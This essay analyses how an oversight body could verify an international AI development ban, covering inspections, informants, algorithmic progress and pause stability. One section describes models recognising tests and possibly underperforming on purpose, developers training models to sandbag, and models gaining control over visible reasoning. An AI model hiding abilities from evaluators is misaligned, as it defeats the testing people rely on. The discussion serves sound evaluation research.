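To draw any conclusions about unlisted sites, the oversight body has to estimate how likely its other searches are to find one. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project, and a year of searching finds nothing. If the search had a 50% chance of finding such a project, the probability that one exists drops to 11%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability only drops to 18%.

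### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Iraq, a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, had an excellent record in IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. But the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones being inspected.

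Iraq had to accept far more intrusive inspections after losing the Gulf War in 1991. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years. At full capacity, the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, could have enriched enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

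Several kinds of evidence exposed Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment. The first inspection team visited in May 1991 and found buildings stripped of equipment. Iraq said the Tarmiya site was a transformer factory, but the team noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. During that visit an electrical engineer fled Iraq and described a huge enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Inspectors had been giving at least six hours' notice, and each time Iraq had deceived them or kept them out. On 28 June they arrived at a military compound unannounced. Guards refused them entry, but the team photographed about 100 trucks driving away with the equipment. Nine days later Iraq declared three enrichment programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never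 reported.

Four years of some of the most intrusive inspections in history had still not revealed everything. Iraq released much more about its centrifuges and bomb design only in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel left the country, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The new information also included a plan for a crash programme that Iraq had begun after invading Kuwait in 1990, the IAEA reported.

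The IAEA's board concluded that its inspectors had to check whether declarations were complete, with nothing left out, as well as correct about the material they listed. Under an AI ban, inspectors would test correctness by checking serial numbers in a declared data centre, and completeness by searching for undeclared data centres. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It is voluntary, and 138 states were applying it by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

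AI research would be much harder to spot than Iraq's magnets. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, whereas eight H100s use about 8 kilowatts.

### Challenge inspections

To deal with undeclared sites, the MIRI draft lets states request challenge inspections when they have credible information about dangerous AI activity. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. Meanwhile, other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors.

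Iraq's ability to frustrate inspections on six hours' notice suggests that 24 hours is too long. Searching vehicles might have stopped Iraq's convoy, but it would do less to protect digital records. The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the Council changes the limit, while Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997) counted 573 inspections of Iraqi sites in about six years, or more than 90 a year. The comparison is a little unfair because most AI inspections would be routine visits to declared sites, but Iraq's programme was easier to see than AI development.

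A bigger problem is that all members of the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, unless the Council excluded the accused country from the decision. The draft's challenge inspections are based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Adopting that voting rule too would make the threat of inspection more credible, though Scher notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

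### The Soviet weapons programme and the value of informants

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly kept developing biological weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999) reports that the programme had five military facilities and another 47 under civilian cover, and employed about 70,000 people. By 1987 it could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week.

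Western intelligence had suspicions but little proof. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A more senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) credits the two men with revealing the full extent of the programme, including the mass production of smallpox as a weapon.

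This is good evidence that informants can reveal what satellites miss, but also that they may take a very long time to do so. The programme had 70,000 staff over the 14 years from 1975 to 1989, which amounts to roughly a million person-years of work before its first major defector. If the staff of a secret AI project with 100 people were equally unlikely to talk, the chance of anyone doing so in a given year would be about 1 in 10,000. If each person had a 1% chance of talking that year, the chance that at least one would talk would be 63%. The Soviet rate is crude, since staff numbers changed and other defectors remain anonymous, but the comparison shows that the chance of exposure depends heavily on whether people feel able to come forward.

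The MIRI draft includes measures meant to raise that chance. It would forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and void any contract term, such as a non-disclosure clause, that stopped them from reporting violations. Mistreating an informant or disclosing a protected identity would breach the treaty. Member states would offer informants asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues also think that people inside a secret project may be afraid of superintelligence. That is plausible for some, though a government would presumably recruit people who were not afraid of it.

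Paying informants might also help. The US financial regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft leaves out rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a whistleblower programme feasible within a year, but says the reporting channels would have to withstand intense state surveillance.

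Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that employees may reveal a violation by accident in an interview. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and a researcher's home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead recommends neutral locations and guarantees of privacy and safety. The second approach seems better, because few people will accuse their own government with one of its officials in the room. A lawyer or an observer from a third country could guard against misconduct instead. Interviewing 5,000 researchers once a year would take 20 interviews each working day, which is manageable.

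### Measuring what inspectors miss

The value of a clean record depends on the detection rate, so the oversight body should measure it. With the host government's consent, a separate team could set up harmless imitations of a violation without telling the inspectors where or when. If the inspectors found 12 out of 20, their detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Sixty clean inspections would then put an upper bound of about 8% on the violation rate, or 14% if the detection rate were only 36%. Real violations might be harder to detect than staged ones, so the oversight body should treat the measured detection rate as optimistic.

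Intelligence agencies provide another check. The MIRI draft has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and encourages other members to use their intelligence services. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that a third country with weak intelligence services might rely on the two rivals to watch each other. That is reasonable as long as each wants to expose the other. But an agency might not disclose a violation if doing so would endanger a source, and neither country would report its own violations.

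Comparing separate sources can also help estimate how many violations nobody has found. Suppose intelligence agencies know of ten illegal sites and inspectors have separately found eight, including four of the agencies' ten. The inspectors therefore found 40% of the sites the agencies knew about. If they also found 40% of all sites, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 different sites, so about six would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

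The method works only if the sources are independent. Under the draft, the Coalition Technical Body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, so shared tips would soon make the lists overlap. Recording who found each site first, before anyone shares it, would help. If some sites are easy for everyone to find, the overlap will again be too large and the estimate of hidden sites too low.

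Sources can also all miss the same thing. Iraq enriched uranium mainly with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Davis and Kay say that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked it. Comparing their lists would therefore have revealed no gap. Even after the first evidence appeared, some specialists found it hard to believe. In AI, the equivalent might be a neglected approach that needs few chips. The teams that design exercises should therefore include some researchers with unfashionable views.

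### Privacy, secrecy, science and false accusations

Some of these methods would put innocent people under constant surveillance. Software that screens requests to AI models reads what users write, and monitoring programs would record what researchers do on their work devices. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such tools for political repression. He proposes automated reviews that report only possible violations and involve a person only when necessary. That would limit what inspectors see but not what the software collects, so governments would also need rules about who holds the data and when to delete it. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

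Governments and companies will worry about their secrets, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. These protections are hard to reconcile with the rule that the Coalition Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French or Indian company would therefore have to trust inspectors to leave its secrets out of their reports.

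The objection from scientific freedom is harder to answer. The MIRI draft would make it illegal to publish or teach banned research. American law has a precedent for this, since it treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule is constitutional. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions narrow, protect work on specific applications such as drug discovery, and let researchers ask for rulings on what is allowed. But it is hard to tell where research will lead. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, so an exemption for specific applications might well have covered it.

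False accusations would be common if inspectors relied on weak evidence. Suppose 50 of 5,000 researchers have broken the rules, and a lie detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the innocent. It would flag 40 violators and 495 innocent people, so about one in 13 of those flagged would be guilty. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the US government repeated his claims at the United Nations.

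The MIRI draft protects only informants who act in good faith and give credible information, and it gives a government accused by another five days to explain itself. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country approve searches. Scher also thinks that even an unreliable lie detector could be useful for prompting further investigation. But with 12 innocent people flagged for every violator, investigators should start with records and code, and keep the researchers' names confidential until they find evidence of a violation.

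## What tests of permitted models show

An AI ban could fail even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose inspectors confirm that no developer has trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP since the ban began. Algorithmic progress could still have made a model trained at that limit in 2030 as capable as one that took a hundred times more computation in 2026. The limit could then permit the dangerous models its drafters meant to prevent. Chip counts and inspections would not reveal the problem, because nobody would have broken a rule. An oversight body has to test the models that the ban permits to detect it.

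Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body may require tests of any model produced by declared training within the limits. The results inform decisions on whether to change the training thresholds, the rules on chips or the list of restricted research. The body's officials run the tests in its facilities or in monitored data centres. Governments may learn which tests the officials ran and perhaps see a summary of the results, but get no access to other countries' models. Scher and colleagues compare this to START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

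The article leaves some gaps. The body "may" require tests, so a cautious or underfunded body could skip them. The article covers only declared training, which seems to leave out models already on the market when the treaty takes effect, and those would probably be the most capable legal models for years. It also doesn't require testing before release or specify what should happen to a model that obeys every limit and turns out to be dangerous. If the developer has already published such a model, lowering the threshold will not undo the release.

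### How fast a fixed limit loosens

One can express algorithmic progress as a factor, g, by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

The simplest way to estimate g is to find two models of different ages that score the same on the same tests. If a 2024 model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a 2026 model matches it with 10^24, the compute required has fallen ninefold in two years, or threefold per year, so g is 3.

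*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study.

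Newer work has made the uncertainty look larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found that the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of between 2 and 400, with a median of around 10, but it describes the method as quite unreliable because there was so little data. Models released close together are a particular problem, since a fivefold reduction between two models a month apart would come out as 5^12, or about 244 million, a year. The paper also estimated how much capability rises each year at a fixed amount of computation, which is what an oversight body most wants to know, and the highest estimate was 16 times the lowest.

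Some of the spread exists because progress depends on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over about ten years. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain in runs of 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the improvement in chips over the same period. Most of the gain in larger runs came from replacing an older design with the transformer. An oversight body that tracked progress on tiny models to save money could therefore miss most of the gain in larger ones.

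*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports an experiment that separated the effects of data and methods. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, a g of 1.9. The experiment was small and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But if data account for most of the progress, a ban on research into algorithms could leave much of that progress untouched. The MIRI draft restricts better training methods, and it is not clear that this covers selecting and cleaning text.

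A g of about 3 is still a reasonable working figure, but values from 2 to 6 are hard to rule out. The table shows how much compute it would take in five years to match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP, and how long that training would run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to declare.

| g | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
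| 1 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 4 × 10^23 | 2 years |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7.5 days |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 6 hours |

The figures in the last row are probably exaggerated, since efficiency gains tend to be smaller in small runs. Even at a g of 3, though, someone with undeclared chips could reproduce in about a week the most capable model the treaty lets anyone train today. So g also determines how often the rules need review.

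### A falling g as evidence that the ban works

Before a ban, developers gain from both better methods and bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation for the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. With a g of 3, the combined gain is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in computation each year. A training threshold stops legal runs from growing past the limit, and a ban on research should push g towards 1. A fall in g from 3 to 1.2 would be fairly good evidence that the research ban was working, and the oversight body could get that evidence without detecting any violations.

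Other things might make g fall. Researchers may have used up the easy improvements, in which case it would have fallen without a ban. A secret project would keep its methods to itself, so they would not show up in legal models. But g could also stay high for a year or two under a ban that works, because legal developers would still be adopting ideas that the leading companies had before the ban.

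Yearly estimates will also be noisy. Suppose the true g is 3, but the measured saving in computation could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Tests one year apart could then put g anywhere between 1.5 and 6. Tests three years apart would narrow the range to between 2.4 and 3.8, but by then the computation needed would have fallen 27-fold, so the oversight body would have to act on the less precise estimates.

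### How fast AI was advancing in 2026

To judge whether a ban has slowed progress, the body needs to know how fast AI was advancing before the ban. The 2026 evidence suggests a faster pace than in earlier years, but people disagree about the cause.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its record of pretraining loss. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on passages of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models give the correct next piece has risen from 37% to 47%.

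*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A steeper fall in loss does not by itself show a higher g, because loss also falls when a company uses more computation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is quite plausible, and if it is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it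 into the future would be a mistake.

The measurement has weaknesses too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss therefore missed nearly all the progress from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. During this period OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, which may distort the comparison. Two broader capability indices show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output.

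METR also investigated Anthropic, this time with access to the company's internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3). The researchers estimated that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

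The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company's rate has doubled once, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It compared how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its estimate probably deserves more weight, but the public data fit both explanations.

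An oversight body would need to know which explanation is right. If AI systems now do much of the research, g could stay high under a ban for as long as people can run those systems on legal chips. If the acceleration came from a single advance in training, g should fall back even without a ban, and people might wrongly credit the ban for the drop.

The Anthropic case also suggests that testing only released models would be a mistake. From the public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that the company's pace had not changed apart from one jump. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included. Article XIII would let the oversight body test such models, because the article applies to declared training whether or not the developer releases the resulting model.

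Another measure of pace is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. To calculate the lag, one finds when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. A short lag means that methods spread quickly, and that the models a ban can never recall are nearly as good as the best ones. Some Chinese developers publish their models, so the six-month Chinese lag that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 gives a rough idea of the open-weight lag. Under a ban, an oversight body might use the same method to report that permitted models match the best models of March 2026, and a year later that they match those of October 2026. Ministers would probably find that easier to follow than a value of g.

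### A test protocol

Results are comparable from year to year only if the tasks stay the same. The oversight body could keep a few hundred secret tasks, including many that no current model can do, and replace any that leak. The tasks should cover the abilities that worry the treaty's members most, such as attacking computer networks and doing AI research.

Developers might not build the best model that the limit allows, so the body should also train its own. Each year it could use the best legal methods and data to train reference models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest would take about 700,000 H100-hours, or roughly $2 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Comparing the three sizes would show whether progress was faster in large runs than in small ones. The project would be capability research, so the treaty would have to exempt it and the body would have to guard the results.

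Testers then have to get the best performance they can out of each model, which researchers call elicitation. They should give the model good tools, let it reason at length, allow it many attempts and train it briefly on similar tasks. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss. Testers should also report how much they spent on each attempt, because a model that fails with a budget of $10 may succeed with $1,000.

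Old models need testing again as well. They can improve after training ends, when people find better prompts, build better tools or let them use more computation. Suppose the body gets these scores, all invented, for two models trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| | Tested in 2027 | Tested in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained in 2027 | 40 | 52 |
| Model trained in 2028 | – | 60 |

The old model gained 12 points from the tools and computation available in 2028, and better training added another 8. Someone who tested only each year's new model would see the 20-point rise and might attribute all of it to better training. Lowering the training threshold would not prevent the 12-point gain. To do that, the body would need to limit how people use models, or research into new ways of using them.

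### What the tests would miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing the test does not prove that the model lacks it. The task may have been badly chosen, the testers may have missed a better prompt, or the model may have given a weaker answer than it could have.

Success on a test also becomes uninformative once models can do most of the tasks. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR could not put a firm upper bound on the model's ability because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant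 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A ban that held back new models would slow this problem, but old models with better tools could still become too capable for the tests to measure.

Benchmarks can also make models look too good, because they favour self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. METR research published in March and listed in its *Notes* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular software benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. An oversight body that accepted its test scores without allowing for this might tighten the limits sooner than necessary and hinder legitimate research.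 Some of its tests should therefore be messy, realistic projects that experts mark by hand.

Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. In METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported having AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which check for bad behaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This does not establish that the models hid any ability, but a model that can recognise when testers are looking for a dangerous skill could underperform on purpose.

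A developer could also train a model to underperform on tests. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to cleaner engine settings. Developers under a ban would have a strong motive, since a high score could lead to stricter limits or block a release. ControlAI's draft bill would punish false or misleading information about precursor skills with up to two years in prison if prosecutors could prove intent to conceal.

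Brief extra training can partly check whether a model is holding back. If a few hundred worked examples raise its score from 20% to 70%, it probably had most of the ability already, because so little training rarely teaches that much. Testers can also look for signs of holding back in the model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. In an April experiment in METR's *Notes*, a small amount of training improved four models' control over their visible reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, raising the measure used from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

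Testers will also overlook abilities that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and accepts that the company may not be testing for them. The oversight body could therefore measure loss on a fixed, secret text. A fall in loss at constant computation would be a warning to look for new abilities, even if scores on the usual tasks stayed flat. The body could also give experts a few weeks to explore each new model without fixed tasks.

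### Limits on computation or on capability

A limit on computation is useful mainly because it works before a dangerous model exists. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run in advance, and inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips and the running time, then stop a run that exceeds the limit. None of this depends on how the model behaves. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models, and it doesn't count computation used after training.

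A limit on capability targets the danger directly, so it need not change each time algorithms improve, and it would allow large models that can't do harm. But testers can measure a capability only after a model has it, and by then the developer may have copied the model or a thief may have stolen it. Developers would also dispute the results, and might have good reason to, because scores depend heavily on how testers draw out a model's abilities.

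ControlAI's draft bill includes a capability-based rule that relies on a list of precursor skills. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, which means that any human involvement is nominal, falls short of meaningful control, or consists of supplying resources or carrying out the system's instructions. Testers can design their tests around this definition. A model that needs an expert to guide each step of a network attack would not qualify, but one that asks a person to open an account and type in commands might. Ministers could prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. They would also have to require developers to identify and manage abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, such as programming, which might carry over into hacking.

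The draft relies on "material improvement", so it could miss small gains that accumulate across models. An expert may not consider a 3% gain in hacking ability meaningful, but ten such gains in a row compound to 34%. Testers should therefore compare each model with both its predecessor and a fixed reference model from the start of the ban.

Pachocki's proposal falls between the two approaches. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed milestone. Better algorithms would not loosen a limit on loss as they do a limit on FLOP. Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve.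 It calls loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies also use different data and divide text differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. If loss became a legal limit, a developer could leave out training data that resembled the test text, which would make the model look less capable than it was.

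A ban should probably set limits based on both computation and capability. The FLOP limit would determine which training runs may start, and tests would determine whether a finished model may be released and whether the FLOP limit is still low enough. The MIRI draft comes close to this, but its Article XIII gives the tests no explicit role in decisions about individual models. One convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability should be enough to lower a limit, but raising it should take more than one set of low scores, because the testers may have missed something. Applied strictly, this standard would tighten the rules every time and eventually restrict harmless research, so the oversight body should say in advance what evidence would justify loosening them. An example would be several years without rising scores, from testers who had shown they could find abilities that a separate team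 had deliberately hidden.

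## What simulations and forecasts say would happen without a ban

Two years into a ban, an oversight body can test permitted models to find out how capable they are. To judge how effective the ban has been, it also needs an estimate of how capable models would have been by then without it. That estimate has to come from simulations, forecasts or a comparison with developers the ban does not cover.

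### Building a baseline

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how much companies will invest and how they will divide their computation among models. It projects that 10 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If everyone obeyed a ban on exceeding 10^26 FLOP from the end of 2026, it would prevent more than 190 models by 2030. But the trend might slow even without a ban. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps. If only 100 models would otherwise exceed the limit by 2030, the ban would prevent 90.

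Forecasters can use judgement where there is no trend to extend. The forecasting platform Metaculus and FLI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 to help judge the effects of policy decisions. An oversight body could ask forecasters how likely the same events are with and without a ban.

Such forecasts go out of date quickly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as thezvi notes, before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability in 24 months, assuming progress at 1.2 times its old rate. At twice the old rate, it would take 14.4 months. If a ban held it off until month 20, the ban would look useless against the original forecast, even though it had delayed the capability by more than five months compared with the corrected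 one.

Comparing restricted developers with unrestricted ones still requires a forecast, because the two groups affect each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without learning from American work. They learn from American models' output, published research, efficiency gains that American companies have proved, and sometimes stolen secrets. A ban that covered only American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

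Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban cuts American progress from 10 points a year to 4, and Chinese progress from 9 to 6 because there is less to copy. The ban has slowed American progress by six points a year, but an analyst using China as the benchmark would subtract China's three-point drop and find only half the true effect. The gap between the two countries also changes for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could widen to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.

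### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, gives a rare direct estimate of the effect of such a measure. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the post, estimated from its modelling that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

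This is likely because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Until the run starts, researchers can use the chips reserved for it to run experiments. They can then apply whatever they have learned in the meantime to the run, so later models might arrive almost on schedule.

The group also modelled waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

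| Measure | Assumed use | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Once, while research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | From January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

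A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week postponement because it applies to each new model and slows the research itself. An oversight body that only counted weeks of postponed training would have ranked the six-week postponement higher and overstated the effect of Anthropic's delay by a factor of 14 to 21.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei regards six weeks as substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This does not necessarily contradict the estimate, since Anthropic could lose its lead in six weeks with little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model.

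The estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay, so it also leaves out the improvements to security and alignment that the delay was meant to allow. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. This could reduce the risk from a given model, make theft harder and slow capability research somewhat. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer international slowdown, so it has some reason to regard small delays as inadequate, although it does consider the 14-day wait useful.

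Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, so outsiders can't check exactly how long this delay is. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

### How long a mutual pause could last

How much a ban achieves also depends on how long governments keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI for 36 months. The scale for the leading country's AI capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Using more chips for research speeds up progress with diminishing returns, so four times as many chips double the pace. More capable AI also speeds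 up research. At full speed, the leading country goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

The follower starts six months behind. It does some research of its own, but 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas and methods it picks up from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely more on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is

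T = ln(1 + u) / d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u = 3.9 and d = 0.133, T is about 12 months. In the full model, where the follower's research accelerates, d = 0.106 gives the same T.

During a mutual pause the gap in capability stays the same, but each country's computing capacity doubles every six months. By month 24 the follower has 16 times as much as at the start, so if it began to cheat, its own research would run four times as fast and it would catch up in 5.74 months. The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time, which Gan calls the response window. If detection took ten months, it would come soon enough for cheating that began at the start of the pause but too late for cheating that began in month 12, when the window is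 8.61 months.

Gan then asks whether countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating without a response, and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other side responds in time. If p is the chance of detection within the window, cheating does not pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which gives p ≥ 32%

As the window shrinks, inspectors need to find violations faster to keep that chance at 32%, so monitoring costs more. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed price, monitoring costs 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

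| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

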